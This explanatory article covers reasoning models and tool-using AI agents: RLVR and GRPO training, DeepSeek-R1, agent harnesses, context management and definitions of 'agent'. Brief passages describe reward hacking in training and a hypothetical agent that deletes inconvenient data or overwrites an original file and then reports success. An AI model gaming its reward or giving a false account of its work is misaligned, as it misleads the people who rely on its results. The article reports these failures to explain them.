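# Reasoning models and AI agents that search, run code and build machine-learning models

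## From chat models to models that reason and act

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Most engineers now use "AI agent" to mean a language model that works towards a goal in a loop, calling other software, such as a search engine or a programming environment, and using each result to choose its next step. Since 2025 the leading AI companies have combined the two in single products, which people use to research questions, repair software, analyse data and train other models.

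Both are built on a language model, a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It adds that token to the text, then predicts the one after. It can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called the context window. Anything outside that window, such as last week's conversation or the second half of a long file, has no influence on the output. After its first training, on web pages, books and code, the network only continues whatever text it receives. Companies then tune it to answer a user's message directly, one reply at a time, which turns it into a chat model like the original ChatGPT.

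Chat models do better on hard questions when the user tells them to work step by step. The text they write before the answer is called a chain of thought. A reasoning model writes one without being told to, often hundreds or thousands of tokens long, before it replies.

Developers turn a chat model into a reasoning model mostly by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make text like the high-scoring attempts more likely. Nobody has to write out the right steps, as long as there is some way to tell a good result from a bad one. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) uses a racing game to show how this differs from imitation. Stephane Ross, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University,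 trained a network to copy his own driving. Ross rarely left the middle of the road, so the network had few examples of how to return to it, and each small drift led to a larger one until the car fell off the track. Reinforcement learning lets a model learn from its own mistakes, which matters more in longer tasks.

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request such as a search query or a command. The harness is the software that runs these calls and returns the results to the model. It also manages what stays in the context window and enforces permissions. A trajectory is the full record of one run, including the model's text, its tool calls and their results.

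### One request, three systems

Suppose a hydrologist has a file of 40,000 river temperatures from twelve measuring stations, and the monthly averages look wrong. The hydrologist asks a model to find out why and fix the problem.

The hydrologist pastes that sentence and the first fifty rows into a chat model. The model lists the usual causes: missing values stored as zeros, duplicate rows, mixed units, and dates in two formats. It may include a short script to test for each. This advice is useful, but the cause is still unknown. The model has received only fifty rows and hasn't run any code, so the hydrologist has to run the script, copy the output back and ask again.

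A reasoning model without tools gets the same fifty rows and spends a minute or two on them. In its chain of thought, it can test one explanation after another by arithmetic. Station 7 reports values between 50 and 59 while its neighbours report 10 to 15, and 10 and 15 degrees Celsius are 50 and 59 degrees Fahrenheit, so station 7 is probably reporting in Fahrenheit. But from fifty rows the model cannot tell whether the station always reported in Fahrenheit or switched at some point, and without tools it cannot correct the file. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was a model of this kind when it came out. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists among the model's limitations that it could not use search engines or calculators.

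The same model becomes an agent when a harness gives it access to the hydrologist's folder and to Python. With only one sentence from the hydrologist, the agent might open the whole file, compute averages by station and month, and find that station 7 departs from its neighbours only from 3 March onwards. It might then open a maintenance log in the same folder, which records a new sensor on that date. It would convert the later readings in a copy of the file and rerun the averages, which would now look normal. Then it would report the cause and the rows it changed.

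Agents can also fail in ways that a model without tools cannot. This one might have overwritten the original file, or it might have deleted the high readings as outliers, obtained plausible averages and reported success. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), adds that an agent can call tools that do not exist or give real ones the wrong input. An agent's bad step may change something directly, whereas bad advice from a chat model has no effect until somebody follows it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, make the same distinction between an AI financial adviser that recommends trades and one that executes them.

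### Three changes that often go together

As chat models developed into agents, they spent more computation on each answer, gained tools, and needed a person to step in less often. Any of these changes can happen without the others.

Models can also improve without tools by using more computation. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the reasoning model o1, reports that accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each question. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 9% for the chat model GPT-4o. When OpenAI took a majority vote over 64 answers to each problem, o1's score rose to 83% but GPT-4o's rose only to 13%, so the extra computation did little for a model that hadn't been trained to use it. Longer reasoning did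 not help with every task, and human raters did not prefer an early version of o1 to GPT-4o on some writing tasks.

Using tools does not require long reasoning. In retrieval-augmented generation, a common design in 2023, software ran a single search on the user's question and placed the documents it found in a chat model's context window, and the model answered from them. If the search missed the relevant documents, the model could not search again. Tool use does not have to involve long unattended runs either. When OpenAI (2025) introduced o3 and o4-mini, reasoning models that could search the web and run Python, it said they typically answered in under a minute.

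How often a person steps in depends on how the system is set up. IMDA separates an agent's action-space, meaning what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, and describes four degrees of human involvement. A person may approve every step; approve the significant ones and be able to take over at any time; approve only critical ones, such as deleting a database; or observe and perhaps audit the work afterwards. The same model with the same tools can run under any of these arrangements. The hydrologist could have insisted on approving each command and would still have been using an agent. A program can also run unattended without being an agent, as a scheduled backup script with no language model may do every night for years.

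The newsletter Interconnects describes thinking, searching and acting as separate building blocks of today's reasoning models. It argues that one name came to cover all three because long chains of thought made search and code execution far more useful. That seems right about the technology, but it leaves out supervision. Users cannot decide how much supervision to give up based on better reasoning alone.

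### What counts as an agent

No definition of "agent" is generally accepted, and the problem is older than language models. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, quotes a 1994 paper in which the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge repeated a colleague's remark that the question of what an agent is embarrasses agent researchers just as the question of what intelligence is embarrasses the rest of AI. Willison, a software developer, once asked for definitions on Twitter and received 211, which a language model sorted into 13 groups. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare seven sources, the earliest of which is Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook. It defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which is broad enough to include a thermostat.

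Three more recent definitions of an agent matter to people who build on language models. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which a programmer fixes the order of steps in advance and the model fills in each one, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. Willison settled on a shorter definition, "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", where LLM stands for large language model. He left out any requirement that a user set the goal, since one model may now set goals for another. OpenAI's press material for its October 2025 developer conference, which Willison also collected, defines an agent as "a system that can do work independently on behalf of the user".

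The first two definitions mostly cover the same systems, but OpenAI's covers a different set. A customer-service program that sorts each incoming complaint, drafts a reply and sends it, always in that order and without a human check, meets OpenAI's definition because it works independently on the company's behalf. Anthropic would call it a workflow. A coding assistant that asks permission before every command is an agent by Anthropic's and Willison's definitions, because the model chooses each step based on the last, but it hardly works independently, as OpenAI's definition requires.

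Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade a system on four scales instead of answering the yes-or-no question. The scales are autonomy, efficacy (its power to affect its surroundings), the complexity of the goals it can pursue, and generality. The autonomy scale, adapted from the one for self-driving cars, runs from a system that acts only as its principal dictates to one that performs every task without oversight. This approach is more useful to a regulator because a system's risk depends on its position on each scale, and changing a model's tools can shift those positions considerably.

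Lawmakers have not settled on a definition of an agent. IMDA gives a working description, "systems that plan and act over several steps with some independence", and concedes that there is no consensus. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) warns that a mistaken definition can lead policymakers to the wrong rules. For judging a particular product, the loop definition has a clear advantage because an engineer can check whether the product meets it by looking at how the software works. Independence is a matter of degree, and marketers can use the term very loosely. But a buyer who knows that a system meets the loop definition still doesn't know how closely to watch it.

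### From WebGPT to tool-using reasoning models

In December 2021, OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) turned GPT-3 into an early language-model agent by giving it a text-only web browser. At each step the model received a summary that included the question and the current page, and issued one command from a short list: search, follow a link, find a phrase, scroll, quote a passage, go back or stop. After at most 100 actions, it wrote an answer from the passages it had quoted. It had learned to use the commands from about 6,000 human demonstrations. Human judges preferred its answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time. They preferred them 69% of the time to the top-voted answers on the Reddit forum that supplied most of the questions. For these results, the model wrote 64 answers to each question and a second model picked the best. WebGPT was therefore already using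 extra computation to answer questions, though not to produce a chain of thought.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) adds written reasoning between the actions. The main tests used Google's PaLM without further training. Its prompt contained a few worked examples made up of thoughts, actions and the results of those actions, and the paper compared this with prompts whose examples contained only reasoning or only actions. In checking claims against Wikipedia, the combination scored 60.9%, acting alone 58.9% and reasoning alone 56.3%. On questions that require two or more Wikipedia passages, reasoning alone scored slightly higher than the combination, 29.4% to 27.4%. These two methods differed more in their mistakes than in their scores. In a hand-checked sample from the Wikipedia questions, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures of reasoning alone and none of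 the combination's. Other reasoning errors accounted for 47% of the combination's failures, against 16% for reasoning alone, and often involved repeating the same thought and action.

The thought-and-action loop caught on, but the explanation for its success has not held up well. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the gains in AlfWorld, a text game of household tasks and one of ReAct's original tests, to prompt examples that closely resembled the test problems, not to interleaving thought with action. Even replacing a word in the examples with a synonym could affect performance. Earlier, in the spring of 2023, two programs popular with enthusiasts, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, ran GPT-4 in a loop with a goal, a to-do list and very little supervision. According to Understanding AI, the lists were usually reasonable, but the model would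 make a small early mistake, fail to correct it and become more and more confused. One reviewer complained that BabyAGI kept rewriting its first task instead of moving on to the second. Most users had given up by the end of the year.

OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1 and an account of its method. To train an experimental version, R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues rewarded correct final answers and a required format but did not constrain the reasoning itself. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its chains of thought grew longer, and it more often checked its work and started again. The researchers expected the next version to use tools, because they thought a training environment for tool use would not be hard to build.

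OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, after using reinforcement learning to teach them when to call a tool as well as how. In OpenAI's example, a user asks how California's summer energy use will compare with last year's. The model can search for utility data, write a forecast in Python, draw a graph and explain it, and it can search again if the first results are poor. Other companies followed with models that balance speed and persistence differently. Interconnects describes xAI's Grok 4 as using a great deal of computation to pursue a goal, and Anthropic's Claude 4 as somewhat weaker at search but almost always faster.

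As of December 2026, the strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Models like these work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Methods for monitoring them as they work are still imperfect.

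## Training a model to reason and use tools

Post-training is everything a developer does to a network after it has learned to predict text. For a reasoning model, the main part is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. A verifiable reward is a score from an automatic check, such as comparing a final answer with the known one or running code against tests. The same method, with a harness added, trains models to use tools.

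### One round of training

Each training round starts with a batch of problems that have known answers. The model writes several answers to each problem. These differ because the software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A checker scores each answer, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the better answers and lowers the probability of those in the worse ones. The adjusted model answers the next batch, and the process repeats for hundreds or thousands of rounds.

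A mark of 1 on a problem that the model always solves carries no information, so the procedure needs some standard of "better". Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm from DeepSeek, compares each answer with the other answers to the same problem. It gives each one a number called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If the model writes eight answers and two are correct, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero, but training pushes the model more strongly towards each correct answer than away from each wrong one. If only one of the eight answers were correct, its advantage would be about +2.65, so a correct answer gets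 more weight when correct answers are rare.

If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is zero too, so programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The problem then adds nothing to the reward-driven part of the update, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. GRPO therefore learns only from problems that the model sometimes solves. Easy problems stop contributing as the model improves, and the hardest ones may never contribute.

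GRPO also limits how far one batch can change the model. Once a token's probability has moved outside a set range around its old value, it stops rewarding further movement in that direction. Many versions add a penalty that grows as the model drifts from an earlier copy of itself. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), has similar limits but evaluates answers using a second network, the value model, which it trains to predict the eventual reward from a partial answer. The value model is usually about as large as the model being trained, so GRPO saves a good deal of memory and computation by not using one.

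### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek applied GRPO to its base model V3, which has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). For the experimental R1-Zero, each step used 32 questions with 16 answers to each, and training ran for 10,400 steps. The reward gave equal weight to correctness, checked against the known answer or by running test cases, and to format, which meant putting the reasoning between the required tags. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to score reasoning tasks because, in its experience, large-scale training against one leads to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

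R1-Zero scored 77.9% on the 2024 AIME at the end of training, and 86.7% with a majority vote over 16 answers. Part of its gain during training depended on a higher limit on answer length. Accuracy and length both jumped when the researchers raised the limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens late in training.

R1-Zero was hard to read, though, and it mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. To make the public model, R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and alternated imitation with reinforcement learning:

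1. The researchers tuned the base model on thousands of readable worked examples. The AIME score after this stage was only 59.0%, well below R1-Zero's.
2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks brought the score up to 74.0%. An extra reward for staying in one language slightly lowered performance, but the researchers kept it for readability.
3. The model wrote many candidate solutions. The researchers kept the best, mixed them with other kinds of writing and tuned the model on the result, about 800,000 samples according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).
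4. A last round of reinforcement learning added rewards from models of human preference, but only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking.

R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, only slightly higher than R1-Zero. Its longer training recipe mostly made the model more usable, with larger gains in following instructions and in the quality of ordinary replies. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's reply to a reference reply, R1 scored 87.6% and R1-Zero 24.7%.

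By the end of 2025, a model with about a fiftieth of R1's parameters had matched its AIME score by using Python. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to GRPO called GSPO, which limits changes in the probability of a whole answer, while GRPO limits them token by token. This makes training more stable, and the Chinese company Alibaba used GSPO for its Qwen3 models. R1 also had little reinforcement learning on software engineering, where agents now do much of their work, because each attempt took too long to check. It barely improved on the ordinary V3 in that area.

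### When the model has to act

In the training described so far, the model receives the whole problem, writes one reply and gets a score. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a single-step decision problem. It describes an agent's task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way to model acting under incomplete information. At each step, the agent observes only part of the world's state. It then acts, and the next state depends on the current state, the action and possibly chance. The agent is trained to maximise the total reward over the whole trajectory, often with less weight on later rewards.

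The hydrologist's agent from the previous section was in this position. Listing the folder would show that a maintenance log existed but not that a sensor had changed on 3 March. Opening the log would give the agent information without changing anything, whereas overwriting the data file would change the data available to every later step.

A trajectory also contains text that the model did not write, such as search results and error messages. If the update treated a retrieved Wikipedia passage like the model's own words, a correct answer would make the model more likely to generate that passage itself. Developers therefore leave tool output out of the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The model can still read the passage, but training adjusts only the probabilities of the tokens that the model wrote.

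In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of leaving tool output out of the loss. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The model reasons, writes a query between two markers, receives three passages and continues, searching again if it needs to. It is rewarded only when its final answer exactly matches the reference answer. With tool output left out of the loss, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1% exact matches across seven sets of factual questions, compared with 34.3% when the passages were included. Over the first hundred training steps, the model's responses became shorter as it dropped filler words, and later they grew longer as it learned to search more often.

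In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to use a Python interpreter for competition mathematics. They took written solutions, replaced hand calculations with code and its output, and discarded any solutions that no longer reached the right answer. They first trained the model to imitate the remaining solutions, then used reinforcement learning with PPO. The reward was +1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise, with no bonus for using Python and no penalty for code that failed. The loss again excluded the interpreter's output.

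ReTool scored 67.0% on the 2024 AIME after 400 training steps, while a version with text-only reasoning reached 40.0% after 1,080. Responses became about 40% shorter during reinforcement learning, since a few lines of code can replace long written calculations. The model also learned to repair its code, although the training examples had not covered such corrections. In one trajectory, a program failed because a function was undefined, and the model then wrote a version with the definition in the right place.

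### Sharing one reward among many steps

An agent may make five tool calls, one of which fails with a syntax error, and still reach the right answer. GRPO then gives every token in the trajectory the same positive advantage, including the tokens in the failed call. If the answer is wrong, GRPO makes the four good calls less likely along with the bad one. Working out which steps helped or hurt the result is the credit assignment problem, and it gets harder as tasks get longer.

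With enough trajectories, some of this averages out, because good steps appear more often in successful ones. But Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *rStar2-Agent*, found that averaging was not enough. They trained models to solve mathematics problems using Python and measured the share of tool calls that failed in trajectories with correct answers. Under ordinary GRPO, this share fell at first, then levelled off at about 10% for a 14-billion-parameter model and 15% for a 32-billion one. The models had learned to reach correct answers despite these errors.

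One remedy would be to score each step or subtract points for failed tool calls. Shang and colleagues did neither because they expected reward hacking and feared that penalties would discourage a model from experimenting early on. They did try making correct trajectories with repeated text less likely to enter training, but accuracy fell, partly because the filter also caught cases where the model had run similar code twice with different inputs to check a result.

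They changed how trajectories are selected instead. For each problem the model writes 32 trajectories, and 16 go into the update. These include half of the failures, chosen at random to keep a variety of mistakes, and half of the successes, chosen with a preference for fewer failed calls and cleaner formatting. The reward still depends only on the final answer. With this change, tool errors kept falling and accuracy rose faster than under ordinary GRPO.

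The resulting 14-billion-parameter model, rStar2-Agent, scored 80.6% on the 2024 AIME and 69.8% on the 2025 exam, compared with 79.8% and 70.0% for DeepSeek-R1. Training took 510 steps and finished within a week on 64 graphics processors. The model had scored 3.3% on the 2024 exam before this training, but that comparison exaggerates the improvement because the researchers had deliberately kept reasoning examples out of the earlier tuning. Alibaba's own reasoning model, built from the same base, scored 79.3% on the 2024 exam. After rStar2-Agent was trained on mathematics, its accuracy on graduate-level science questions also rose, from 42.1% to 60.9%, but its score on a general test of tool calling fell from 63.1% to 60.8%.

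PPO's value model offers another way to divide the reward across a trajectory, since it can predict at each point how likely the trajectory is to succeed. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that these predictions are very hard to learn when the only reward comes at the end. In the Search-R1 experiments, PPO trained more steadily, while GRPO learned faster but eventually collapsed. PPO scored well above GRPO when training began from the 7-billion-parameter base model (0.431 to 0.350) but slightly below it when training began from the chat version (0.385 to 0.396), so neither algorithm was clearly better.

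### Prompting, imitation and reinforcement learning

A developer can also give a model tools without reinforcement learning. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) divides the methods into prompting, supervised learning from examples, and learning from rewards. Jin and colleagues compared several of these methods using the same family of 7-billion-parameter models and, for the methods that used search, the same retrieval system.

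| Method | Average score on seven question sets |
|---|---|
| Answer directly, no search | 0.181 |
| Prompt the model to alternate reasoning and search (two methods) | 0.206 and 0.239 |
| One search before answering | 0.304 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.207 |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 0.276 |
| Reinforcement learning with search | 0.431 |

A model this small did worse when prompted to run its own searches than when given the results of a single search. After reinforcement learning, it did better running its own. Even so, the best score was an exact match on fewer than half the questions, and the trained model scored only 0.196 on MuSiQue, whose questions require linking several facts.

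Prompting requires no training, so a developer can describe a new tool and use it the same day. This matters for a company whose internal software isn't in any model's training data. But the instructions take up space in the context window on every run, and behaviour over long tasks is less stable.

Supervised learning teaches a model how to format a tool call and when one is usually made. It needs examples, and recording people is slow and expensive, so developers generate many of the examples automatically. Toolformer, an early system that Hu and colleagues describe, inserted candidate calls into ordinary text and kept those whose results made the following words easier to predict. ToolLLM later trained on more than 16,000 real web interfaces. A model trained on good examples gets little practice in recovering from bad moves, a weakness Stephane Ross also found with his racing game.

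Reinforcement learning provides that practice, because the model trains on situations that result from its own mistakes. The model can also learn to use tools at better moments than the examples showed. But reinforcement learning requires a reliable check, a safe place to run the tools and a lot of computation. The model must also succeed some of the time, so that there is something to reinforce.

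ReTool allows the cleanest comparison of imitation with reinforcement learning. The original model scored 26.7% on the 2024 AIME. Imitating solutions with code raised this to 40.9%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 67.0%. Imitation alone did about as well as text-only training that used both stages. All three systems in this section combine methods to some degree. Search-R1 relies on a prompt to explain its search markers, and ReTool and rStar2-Agent start their training with examples. Hu and colleagues expect commercial systems to combine all three methods.

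### Where training environments come from

An environment for training an agent consists of tasks, working tools and a way to check the result. Building an environment takes considerable engineering, even with a single tool. One training step of rStar2-Agent could produce 45,000 calls to Python. Shang and colleagues spread these calls over processors across the whole cluster, and results came back in 0.3 seconds on average. They also ran the code separately from the training program, because code written by a model may hang or start processes that are hard to stop.

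The researchers also had to filter the training problems. They collected over 100,000 mathematics problems from earlier training sets, an online forum and the programming site Project Euler, and kept 42,000. They accepted only whole-number answers, because existing checkers could fail to recognise that (a+b)(b+c)(c+a) and (a+c)(c+b)(b+a) are the same expression, and so penalise a correct solution. By the end of the second stage of training, the model solved more than 70% of the problems in a batch on every attempt, so the advantages for those attempts were zero. The researchers tested the model again on the whole set, removed every problem it solved in all eight attempts, and continued training with the remaining 17,300.

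By 2026 researchers had several ways to avoid building each environment by hand. Hu and colleagues describe RLFactory, a software kit that simulates tools and computes rewards for whole trajectories, and AgentRL, which gives different tasks a common interface so that a model can train on many of them together. Some projects use real software. DigiRL's agents practise on Android devices, and SEAgent's agents explore an operating system and assemble their own training examples.

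Agent0 has the model generate its own tasks near the limit of its current ability, with no outside data. Tasks at that level suit GRPO, because a model trained with it learns most from problems of moderate difficulty. But the check on its answers is harder to trust, because nobody has worked out the right answers to the generated problems beforehand.

### New ability or more reliable ability

Reinforcement learning raises models' scores, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches them anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 2%, pass@1 is also 2%, but pass@256 is about 99%.

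Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average success rate for a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, the base model solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern across models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems on a single attempt, but their base models overtook them after tens to hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses explain little of this. The researchers read the base model's correct answers to 25 of the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of them. They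 concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to produce good solutions that its base model could already produce, but does not add new ones. Distillation, in which a model imitates the written reasoning of a stronger one, did extend what a model could solve.

The measurements have held up, but the conclusion is open to challenge. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual recipe would lower pass@256 even if the model were learning new things. Training commonly uses eight attempts per problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the estimated success rate is about 1/8, which already puts pass@256 at almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it can narrow the range of solutions the model writes. In their runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, training from the fifth to the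 twentieth pass through the data raised single-attempt accuracy on two harder tests from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues also tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems stopped being solvable. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. The model would have learned nothing from these problems under GRPO, but the researchers used a simpler reward of −1 for each wrong answer, which makes failed attempts less likely and leaves more probability for other solutions.

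This is good evidence that the losses are avoidable, but weaker evidence of new ability. The best version of the method raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of only three problems out of 30. On the other three tests, pass@256 changed by less than half a point. A model that fails a problem 256 times may also still be able to solve it at a very low rate.

Cai and colleagues obtained larger gains with help from a stronger model. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of a model's ability, fine-tuned it on the stronger model's solutions to about twenty of them, and then ran GRPO. This raised average pass@256 across five models by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by half a point. However, the new solutions may have come from the stronger model, which would fit Yue and colleagues' findings on distillation. Cai and colleagues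 also cite other researchers who report that longer and more carefully controlled reinforcement learning can widen a model's range without such help.

Studies of the networks' internals have produced mixed results. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were undetectable early in training and clearly present by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed which answers a model gives but did not reshape its internal representations of arithmetic errors. Both findings can be true because the first study looked for new features anywhere in the reasoning, while the second tested one kind of knowledge.

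Part of the disagreement comes from treating skill and reliability as separate. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites experiments in which models learned to combine skills they already had from their initial training, but it leaves open whether they can learn entirely new ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that long solutions are hard to get right because every step has to succeed, and the chances of success at each step multiply.

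Suppose training raises a model's success rate on each step of a 20-step task from 80% to 95%. If the steps are independent and errors can't be repaired, the chance of finishing the task rises from about 1% to 36%. The untrained model would still finish at least once in 256 attempts about 95% of the time, so under the pass@k test the ability would count as present before training. Over 50 steps, the same change raises the chance of finishing from about 1 in 70,000 to 8%. The untrained model would almost certainly fail all 256 attempts, so the ability would count as new under the same test.

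Repeated attempts are also less useful to an agent's user than pass@k suggests. A user who cannot recognise the right result gains nothing from having it somewhere among 256 attempts, and an agent that sends emails or changes a live database may get only one attempt. But a programmer with good tests can run an agent many times and keep the version that passes, so a rare solution is valuable. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns for this reason that a model that can no longer find rare solutions is less useful for search, even if its first answer is better.

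## Giving an agent tools, memory and permissions

Training can teach a model when to request a tool and how to word the request, but the harness has to carry it out. It does so by repeating a short procedure:

1. The harness puts the user's goal in the context window, along with standing instructions and a description of each tool.
2. It sends all this text to the model.
3. The model writes either a tool call or a final reply.
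4. If the model wrote a call, the harness checks it against the permission rules, runs it, and adds the call and its result to the context.
5. The harness goes back to step 2 unless a stopping rule applies.

A run usually stops when the model writes a reply without a tool call. It can also stop when it reaches a limit on steps, time or tokens, or when a person interrupts it. Lambert's *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents* implements the loop in little more than a dozen lines of code.

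The model has only a description of each tool, which gives the tool's name, a sentence on what it does, and the arguments it takes. In one of Lambert's examples, a tool called "search_movies" searches movies by title and requires one argument, a text query. If a description leaves out the required date format, the model has to guess, and may get the format only from an error message.

### A six-step run

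Suppose the hydrologist now wants the July average for each of the twelve stations in a new file, july.csv, and wants readings.csv left unchanged. The context begins with this request, an instruction to ask before deleting or overwriting data, and descriptions of three tools. One runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), one creates files and one edits them. Each step then adds a tool call and its result to the context.

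| Step | Call from the model | Result from the harness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shell: `ls` (list the folder) | `maintenance.txt readings.csv` |
| 2 | Shell: `head -2 readings.csv` (show two lines) | `station,time,temp` and `1,2026-01-01 00:00,4.1` |
| 3 | Create `july.py`, with nine lines of Python | `Created july.py` |
| 4 | Shell: `python july.py` | `KeyError: 'date'` |
| 5 | Edit `july.py`: replace `'date'` with `'time'` | `1 replacement made` |
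| 6 | Shell: `python july.py; cat july.csv` | `station,july_mean` and twelve rows |

When the model writes the call in step 4, its input is the opening text plus the calls and results of steps 1 to 3. The error doesn't end the run, because the harness returns it as text and the model can respond to it. After step 6 the model writes that july.csv is ready, with no further call, and the harness stops.

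The model retains nothing between steps, so the harness sends the whole history each time. If the opening text takes P tokens and each step adds d tokens, a run of n steps sends nP + dn(n − 1)/2 tokens. With P = 5,000, d = 1,000 and n = 100, that is about 5.5 million tokens, although the history never exceeds 105,000. Model providers charge less for text repeated from the previous step, but long runs still cost much more than short ones.

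### General or specialised tools

A shell may be the only tool an agent needs, because it can read and search files and install and run programs. Its description takes up little of the context window, and the model can combine several operations in one command. Specialised tools have fewer uses, but they let the harness check more of what the model does. For example, a file-editing tool can block changes to a file that the model has not read, or check for syntax errors after every edit.

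*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a harness on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. One version offered a shell alongside tools for reading, writing, editing and searching files and fetching web pages. The other offered only the shell. The shell-only version raised the success rate of the largest model, Nemotron-3 550B, from 65.8% to 69.4% and roughly halved the cost, but it lowered the success rate of the smallest, Nemotron-3 30B, from 25.2% to 10.2%. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, two-thirds of the small model's shell-only runs ended after it called tools that the harness did not offer.

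The best choice of tools depends on the task as well as size. A shell alone lowered Mistral-Medium-3.5's success rate from 68.6% to 45.4% on the software issues but raised it from 37.1% to 43.8% on the command-line tasks. Users therefore have to try the model on the intended kind of work before choosing its tools.

Some organisations have thousands of internal services, and their descriptions would fill the context window before the agent started work. *DeepAgent* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) gave the model a tool that searches for other tools. The model writes a query, the harness compares it with an index of descriptions, and only the closest matches enter the context. On tasks using a film database, the trained agent succeeded 55% of the time when it had to find its tools and 89% when the harness supplied the right ones. Searching saves space, but the agent can miss the tool it needs.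 For a small, stable set of tools, it makes more sense to list them all in the context.

### Keeping a long run within the context window

A coding agent may read dozens of files and run a test suite many times, so its history can outgrow the context window. The harness can replace old tool results with a short note, which takes little compute but loses detail. It can also have a model summarise older steps, which preserves the general course of the work but requires another model call and may omit a fact that becomes important later. Notes that the agent keeps in a file survive both methods, but they help only if the agent writes down the right things and rereads them.

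Fan and colleagues tested several of these methods with windows of four sizes. With a 32,000-token window, the methods raised average success on the software issues by 35.7 percentage points over a harness that did not manage the history and failed when the window overflowed. With a 128,000-token window, the gain was only 2.7 points. Most of the gain came from avoiding overflow, which ended 79% of unmanaged runs with the smaller window and 9% with the larger. The methods had similar success rates. The cheapest overall deleted bulky old results when the history passed 60% of the usable window, and summarised only if the history still exceeded 85%.

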